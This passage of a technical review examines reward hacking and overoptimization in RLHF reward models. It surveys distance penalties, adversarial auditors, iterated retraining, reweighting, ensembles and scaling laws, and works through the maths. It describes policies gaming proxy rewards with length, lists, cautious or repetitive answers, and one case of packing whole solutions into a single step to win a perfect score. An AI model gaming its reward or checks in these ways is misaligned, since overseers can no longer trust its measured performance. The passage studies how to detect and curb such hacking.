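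In an ordinary reward model's embedding, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking, so Miao and colleagues restrict their method to InfoRM. This seems to conflict with the AdvPO experiments, where an ordinary reward model's last-layer uncertainty rose along with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The results could both be right, because the AdvPO experiments averaged over many responses, and average uncertainty can rise with the gap even if distance in the embedding doesn't reliably show whether a single response is hacked. The evidence against ordinary embeddings is also weak, because it comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances.

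### Penalising distance

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during policy optimization. The policy maximises

r(x, y) − γ × D(s)

with γ = 0.1 working best. The table compares policies trained with this penalty against policies trained with no penalty or with a KL penalty. All of them used InfoRM as the reward model, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

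| Language model | No penalty, helpful prompts: wins–losses (%) | No penalty, harmful prompts: wins–losses (%) | KL penalty, helpful prompts: wins–losses (%) | KL penalty, harmful prompts: wins–losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |
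| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

The distance penalty outperformed the alternative in every comparison. Its advantage over the unpenalised policy was largest on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, where the unpenalised policy still showed some hacking. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest on helpful prompts, where the KL penalty seems to have limited useful changes. The distance penalty also lowered the share of outliers, but that is weak evidence of less hacking because the penalty acts directly on distance.

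For their theoretical justification, Miao and colleagues again assume that the reward is linear in learned features, here the output of a fixed encoder. They apply the ellipsoid argument to obtain the pessimistic score v̂ · s minus a multiple of √(sᵀM⁻¹s), then replace M with a multiple of Σ and measure s from the reference mean. In the experiments, however, the encoder learned its features from the same preferences as the rest of the network, and the reward is a nonlinear function of s.

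Replacing M with Σ also assumes that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the reference policy, but they answer the same prompt. Suppose one entry of s represents length, and 90% of its variance comes from the prompt because coding questions get long answers. The prompt's contribution cancels in every comparison, so M is ten times smaller in this direction than the derivation implies, and the true uncertainty is about three times larger. The comparisons also came from Anthropic's public datasets, not from the reference policies in the experiments. The GPT-4 results support the penalty as a heuristic, but the derivation does not give a valid error bound.

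### What distance misses

An outlier may be an improvement rather than a hack, because a policy has to change its responses to improve them. Mahalanobis distance ignores the direction of the change, so if an entry of s represented correctness, a response three standard deviations more correct than average would receive the same penalty as one three standard deviations less correct. The reward could still favour the more correct response, but the penalty would reduce its advantage over an average one.

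A response can also be a hack without being an outlier. If the reward model has no feature for what went wrong, as with the real and invented citations that shared an embedding, the distance cannot reflect it. GPT-4's criteria covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which are easy to notice. A fluent answer with an invented source would count as normal under those criteria, so the close match between outliers and hacks may not hold for such answers.

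A hack that changes the embedding can still go undetected when the embedding has many entries. With 128 entries, the squared distance averages 128 for the reference policy, and the test flags values above about 168. If the policy moves every response four standard deviations along a single entry that represents length, the average squared distance rises only to 144, and the test flags about 9% of responses. A test of the length entry alone would flag 92%. Miao and colleagues transform the embeddings before testing so that outliers stand out more, which may reduce this problem.

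The test also flags only large distances, so it can miss a loss of variety like the one in *CoRe*. If a policy's responses all gathered near the reference average, their distances would shrink and the test would flag none of them.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a trained detector instead of distance. A policy called the Hacker searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while an Auditor learns to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The Auditor can learn which directions in those representations matter, and training it in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. But it can detect an exploit only if the representations contain some trace of it.

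### Retraining on new comparisons

The most direct way to address drift is to collect judgements on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a policy of 410 million parameters and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the answers, and a proxy was retrained from the same pretrained network with a new random head, so its features could change every time.

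In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 also avoided the collapse. That proxy had no more data than the first one, so its advantage came from having data from the region the policy had moved to. This agrees with fixed-feature theory. But improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

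Those results came from policies that restarted from the reference policy in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in its responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had warned that a reward model's errors are hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. With fixed features, similar responses have small feature differences, so comparing them adds little to the data matrix M. If the differences are a tenth as large, reaching the same precision takes 100 times as many comparisons.

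*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers one explanation for the loss of variety. It splits the policy's empirical NTK into the same embedding and gradient parts described earlier. Embeddings of different texts were similar, with an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If all such similarities are non-negative, the embedding part of an update on a rewarded response raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. This makes the policy more confident in what it already writes. In an experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the first token's distribution became steadily more concentrated during training. The analysis recomputes the kernel at each step, so it does not show that the policy trains lazily, and it does not measure changes in a reward model.

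### Reweighting old comparisons

Because new judgements are expensive, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the original comparisons with different weights. The paper starts from the observation that if a reward model can't represent the gold reward exactly, its best approximation depends on which responses it needs to score accurately. In the earlier example where people value length up to a point, a linear model learns a slope of 0.75 when fitted to lengths 0 and 1, but −1.25 when fitted to lengths 4 and 5. Even unlimited data on the short responses would give the wrong slope for a policy that writes long ones.

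Their method multiplies the loss on each comparison by

w = [ π(y⁺ | x) × π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺ | x) × π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the reference policy that wrote the responses. With unlimited data, this recovers the best reward model for the current policy. The error bound for limited data is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous. If the current policy makes each token of two 50-token responses 1.1 times as likely, the comparison gets a weight of about 13,800.

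To control this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which reduces a weight of 13,800 to 1.01. Even a pair that has become 10⁸⁷ times less likely keeps a weight of 0.82. The retrained reward model therefore learns from nearly the same data as the original. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the reference policy. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

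| Task | Policy | Standard training | Two retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Short chat responses | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat responses | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large on summaries, but reweighting may not be the main cause. In a separate single run with Pythia 1B, changing only the KL penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Also retraining the reward model raised it to 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. A newly trained reward model may also have different flaws from the old one, which would help even if every weight were 1. The clearest support for reweighting comes from a two-dimensional toy problem with full weights, where retraining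 made a small network accurate again near the current policy.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model during PPO without new judgements, and reports that the true reward rises faster. Its method trains the reward model so that the embeddings of old and new responses have similar distributions. Because this training directly reduces the distance between those distributions, a small distance would not show that the scores had become more accurate.

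### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which adds information from the policy to a largely frozen reward model. R2M collects the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response, and an attention module combines them with the reward model's embedding. The hidden states' share of the final embedding grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the reward model's head. A policy update can therefore change the embedding of the same text even before the reward model's weights change.

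R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. It then trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and an extra term that widens differences between scores. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each response to a chat prompt with a standard answer.

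| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 30.2 | 28.4 | 2,186 |
| Only the head updated | 31.8 | 31.0 | 2,150 |
| R2M | 38.2 | 34.5 | 2,011 |
| R2M with noise instead of hidden states | 26.4 | 25.4 | 2,276 |

The last row suggests that the hidden states carry useful information, and the shorter responses suggest that R2M did not succeed by rewarding length. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is impressive for a method without new labels. With self-labelling, though, if the reward model gives its highest score to a long, wrong answer, the next update treats that answer as preferred and tends to widen the error. The hidden states would have to change the ranking to correct the error.

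### Which step of the proof fails

The fixed-feature proof can still work when the policy chooses the responses. Suppose φ stays fixed and annotators compare the current policy's responses in each round. The feature difference dᵢ then depends on the annotators' earlier choices, which shaped the reward model and hence the policy, but not on the noise in the choice the annotator is about to make. The noise therefore still averages zero, and a concentration inequality for sequential data gives a valid ellipsoid with a somewhat larger radius. Theorems about learners that choose their own comparisons use this argument.

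Refitting φ breaks the argument, because the new network recomputes the old differences with features it learned from the annotators' choices. The noise may then not average out in the proof's third step. In the earlier example of a feature that memorised 100 random choices, that step's noise term, gᵀM⁻¹g, equals 25, compared with an average of 0.25 for a feature independent of the choices. The ellipsoid's radius would have to be ten times larger, or 100 times larger with 10,000 comparisons. This is the worst case, but we can't tell from the proof how close a particular network is to it.

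Refitting can also stop coverage from accumulating. With fixed features, every comparison adds to M, so the uncertainty about a given response never rises. After refitting, developers must recompute M in the new features, and the old comparisons may hardly vary in a direction that now matters. The true weights v\* change along with φ, and there may be no weights that reproduce the gold reward. The kernel regime avoids these problems because refitting barely changes the features.

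Reweighting and self-labelling raise related problems. Ackermann and colleagues treat the weights as independent of the comparisons when they prove their error bound, but the weights come from a policy trained against a reward model that had already learned from those comparisons. Liu and colleagues liken this feedback to adaptive data analysis, in which the results of one analysis influence the next. R2M's labels come from its own scores, so their errors need not average to zero even if φ never changes.

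If developers collect new comparisons in each round, they could apply the repair suggested earlier by training φ on the comparisons from earlier rounds and fitting the head only on the latest ones. The head would have less data, though, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training the whole network on all the comparisons.

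## Does measured overoptimization look as fixed-feature theory predicts?

Measured overoptimization matches fixed-feature theory only at first. If the features are normally distributed and both the proxy and the gold reward are linear in them, the gold reward should rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and never fall. In experiments, it often rises this way at first, then peaks and falls. But the fall does not prove that the reward model learned its features, because models with fixed features can overoptimize too, even a simple table of scores.

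### How Gao and colleagues measured the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

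Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold reward gained follows

best-of-n: d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·log d)

where a sets the early gain and b determines how soon the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b), so halving b makes the peak twice as high and puts it twice as far out. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, where KL is 5.9. It then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where KL is 10.

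Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimizing against them did less damage at high KL. More preference data also helped, though a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, with a and b unchanged, the gold reward is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. A second round adds 0.69bd and a fourth adds 0.29bd, which fits the slowdown that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds.

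With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Networks that learn features might start slowly because they must find a feature before they can use it. A linear model on fixed features would also start slowly, because its loss should at first fall below chance roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Gao and colleagues report losses of 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, where chance is 0.693. The improvement over chance therefore grew 5.4 times when the data grew four times, which is only slightly faster than proportional.

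The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then rose as a 12-million-parameter proxy chose from more responses. From 10 responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

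Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so it probably changed the policy in many ways unrelated to the reward. At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Best-of-n is a better test of the theory because it stays closer to the exponential tilt that the theory describes.

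### What a linear proxy predicts

Suppose the features φ of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with covariance Σ under the reference policy. The proxy reward v̂ · φ has standard deviation s, the gold reward v\* · φ has standard deviation s\*, and their correlation is ρ. We can derive the effect of tilting the policy by the proxy at temperature β in three steps.

1. Multiplying a normal density by exp(v̂ · φ / β) shifts its mean by Σv̂/β and leaves its covariance unchanged.
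2. The KL divergence for this shift is v̂ᵀΣv̂ / (2β²) = s² / (2β²), so s/β = √2 × √KL.
3. The average gold reward rises by v\*ᵀΣv̂ / β, which equals ρ × s × s\* / β.

Combining the last two steps gives

gold reward gained = ρ × √2 × √KL × s\*

With ρ = 0.6 and √KL = 2, the gain is about 1.7 gold standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches the same KL with 148 samples and gains about 1.6. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic because, for normally distributed rewards, it means the proxy ranks 70% of pairs correctly.

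This gain is a fixed fraction of the largest possible gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √2 × √KL standard deviations. A proxy with ρ = 0.6 achieves 60% of that limit at every KL.

With normal features, the gold reward never turns down as β falls. It changes in proportion to the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards under the current policy, so a peak requires this covariance to reach zero. Tilting doesn't change Σ when the features are normal, so the covariance keeps its initial value. The same reasoning explains why the gold reward kept rising in Yu and colleagues' Gaussian model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the zero-covariance condition to locate the peak for a softened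 version of best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score, so it cannot peak. They therefore attribute the peak mainly to failures outside the proxy's training distribution, such as rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Their proxy scores also depart slightly from what a normal distribution would give. Under best-of-n, a normally distributed score should rise a little faster than √KL. The gain divided by √KL is 1.30 standard deviations at n = 10 and 1.33 at n = 1,000. The measured scores rose slightly more slowly than √KL, which suggests that very high scores were rarer than in a normal distribution.

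### Peaks with fixed features

The gold reward can peak if the features are not normal or if the gold reward is not linear. In the earlier example, the features (quality, length) have estimated weights (1, 0.3) and true weights (1, −0.2). Suppose the two features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normal, ρ is 0.88 and the gold reward rises forever.

Now suppose an answer is either right or wrong, so quality is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Tilting soon makes nearly every answer right. After that, the policy can raise the proxy only by writing longer answers, which lowers the gold reward. The table also includes a case with one normally distributed feature, length ℓ, where the proxy is ℓ and the gold reward is ℓ − ℓ²/4.

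| √KL | Gold reward gained: both features normal | Quality is right or wrong | Gold reward curved in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.82 | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 5.09 | −0.11 | −2.34 |

In the right-or-wrong case, the gold reward is exactly linear in known features, and the only error is a poor estimate of the weight on length. Fixed-feature theory predicts this kind of failure when a policy maximises a plain estimate, so it allows overoptimization. It rules out a peak only if the features are also assumed to be normally distributed.

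In the curved case, the gain is √2·d − d²/2. Setting a = √2 and b = ½ in the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n gives the same expression. The gain has this form whenever the features are normal, the proxy is linear and the gold reward is quadratic, so even the shape of the measured curve does not require learned features. The curved case is also an example of a missing feature, because adding ℓ² to the embedding would make the gold reward linear. But a missing feature that was normal and independent of the others would only lower ρ, without causing a peak.

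Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use a reward model with no features, just a table with one score for each of three responses. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. As in the four-response example from their 2023 paper, the single comparison favours the worse response with probability 0.27. If it does, the third response's score rises without limit, and a policy that optimises that score gets a true reward of zero.

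A small change to the example makes the average gold reward rise and then fall. Suppose the reference policy chooses the third response 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, and training stops when the scores are 1, 0 and 3. The average gold reward starts at 0.50, rises to 0.66 at β = 1, then falls to 0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 0.33. At first the tilt mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. Later the third response gets most of the probability because its high score outweighs its rarity under the reference policy.

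In a single simulated run of a larger version, with 60 comparisons, pessimism did not prevent overoptimization. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it failed because their guarantee requires a limit on the scores and the run had none. Their remedy, which also doesn't involve features, is that after each pass through the data, they replace every label with a blend of the old label and the model's current prediction. The labels of rarely compared pairs then drift towards 50–50 before their scores have moved much. This also worked for neural reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold reward kept rising, whereas with standard training it fell after a few thousand PPO steps.

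Noisy labels on rare comparisons can't explain every peak, because the labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments contained no noise. But the table shows that overoptimization alone is not evidence of feature learning. Sometimes the cause is the rule that turns the learned model's judgments into a reward, rather than the model itself. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes mathematics training in which the reward was the fraction of solution steps that a model judged correct. Under one version of this rule, the policy put whole solutions into a single step to get a perfect score.

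### Measurements since 2025

Khalaf and colleagues measured best-of-n sampling with 12,600 responses per prompt and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs the gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall. In others the proxy was such a poor match that any optimization lowered the gold reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also reports reward hacking on some datasets but not on others. Its scaling law, based on the extreme values of normal distributions, fits best-of-n accuracy well.

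Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that under best-of-n, the average of any bounded gold reward either changes in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The theorem needs a further condition. For example, suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score, 1 again above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. Its average rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and rises to 0.99 at n = 500. The average has a single peak if the expected gold reward rises up to some proxy score and falls beyond it. Without that condition, a developer who stops increasing n at the first peak may stop too early.

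Aouad and colleagues studied how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory each response has its own independent, normally distributed gold reward, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses that were not compared. If each prompt has m comparisons of its own, the most that any policy can gain is

√2 × √( the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2m) ) gold standard deviations

With 300 comparisons per prompt, the limit stops rising at a KL of 6.4, where it is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this maximum to only 4.2 standard deviations. The experiments testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. The predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

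A linear reward model should gain little from more data once it has many more comparisons than features. If it has 4,096 features and its only error comes from noise in the estimated weights, ρ would be roughly 1/√(1 + 4,096/n) after n comparisons, ignoring constants. That is 0.71 after 4,096 comparisons and 0.98 after 100,000. The slow, continuing improvement that Aouad and colleagues measured looks more like what we would expect from a model that learns about responses separately than from a linear one. But it is not evidence for feature learning, because their theory has no features.

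Newer reward models often write a verdict instead of computing a score with a linear head. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. The team used each smaller judge to train policies with online DPO, which repeatedly collects verdicts on the current policy's responses.

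On a fixed set of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak gold ratings. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 961, compared with 803 for the policy trained with the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge's policy then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no preference training was rated higher, at 542.

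This result conflicts with the normal, linear prediction, in which accuracy on the reference policy's responses determines ρ, and ρ determines the gain at every KL. It also counts against the hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, for which Gao and colleagues found weak support. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, which confounds the comparison, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still, the result adds to the evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set does not determine how a reward model behaves under optimization.

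### When errors have heavy tails

The fixed-feature guarantees rely on bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that without this bound, a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward with very little KL divergence and no improvement in the gold reward. This can happen when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

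Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t². The reference policy produces a response with an error above 1,000 once in a million tries. Suppose another policy produces such responses once in a thousand tries and otherwise matches the reference policy. Those responses have an average error of 2,000, so the average proxy reward rises by about 2, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.006. Using errors above a million, a policy can achieve the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 2.

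This cannot happen if the reward is bounded. If all rewards lie in an interval of width w, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to w × √(KL/2), which is about 0.5 for w = 10 and a KL of 0.006.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 short responses from Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, with a longer tail at the low end. Scores from a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B were also approximately normally distributed on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. In a search for high-scoring token sequences, the best scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Using that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13 units of KL divergence.

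These results suggest that the errors also have light tails, although sampling can't rule out rare extremes. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore an unlikely explanation for the peaks in ordinary experiments. The results also show that a proxy with nearly normal scores can still be overoptimized, because whether a peak appears depends on the joint distribution of proxy and gold rewards.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward and an independent error both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the gold reward grows without limit as β falls. They infer that the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from dependence between the error and the gold reward. In their example, the gold reward is standard normal, and the proxy equals it except when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2.

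This proxy has light tails and is right on average at every level of gold reward. If a policy keeps only responses with proxy scores above 1, their average gold reward is 0.74. With a cutoff of 4, it is only 0.32, because most scores that high are due to error. A direct calculation shows that the average eventually climbs towards 1 as the cutoff rises, although Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to zero. Either way, it stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

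### Errors that reward models share

Training several reward models and trusting them only where they agree seems a natural protection against overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models from the same pretrained network, changing only the random initial head and the order of the data. They optimised either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance.

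Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, both methods eliminated overoptimization and improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Under PPO, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced the gold reward.

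Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less protection. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. When best-of-n used one reward model to pick a response, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it.

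On Reddit summarization, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of such models from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. Under PPO, the gold reward often fell for single models and ensembles from one pretraining run, but rarely for ensembles from several pretraining runs.

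The normal, linear model explains why diversity matters. Suppose a proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and its correlation with the gold reward, ρ, is 0.6. Averaging five such proxies with unrelated errors raises ρ to 0.86, which increases the gold reward by 43% at every KL. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging raises ρ only to 0.63. The shared error also doesn't show up as disagreement among the five scores, so their spread understates the error.

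The last-layer uncertainty formula has an extreme form of this weakness because it approximates the disagreement within a very large ensemble of heads that share one embedding. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection to both the original pessimistic method and AdvPO, which account for the limited number of comparisons but not for what pretraining left out of the features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison consistent with this objection, where ensembles with separate LoRA add-ons, which can change the features, prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

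The AdvPO experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since last-layer uncertainty tracked the proxy–gold gap better than an ensemble did, but that ensemble used smaller reward models. Last-layer uncertainty does have an advantage over ensembles, because it grows with distance from the training data in feature space, whereas the members of an ensemble can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

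Eisenstein and colleagues found several hacks that even ensembles from different pretraining runs shared. Summaries became twice as long when the reward measured quality, and shorter, with fewer numbers, when it measured factual accuracy. In the most revealing case, an assistant learned to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but after PPO they made up roughly 50% of the assistant's responses when it was trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its five members.

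Poor coverage of a feature would not easily explain this. Each reward model was trained on about 22,000 comparisons. If the two responses in a comparison used lists independently, about 3,200 comparisons would have lists in only one response. Even a tenth as many would determine the weight on a fixed "list" feature to within about 0.1, as long as lists did not always occur with some other property, so a pessimistic penalty would hardly discourage lists. The networks may have responded to something that accompanies lists, such as the number of separate suggestions, or scored the policy's lists differently from those in the data. Measuring the reward models' features on the policy's own lists, before and after preference training, could help distinguish these explanations.
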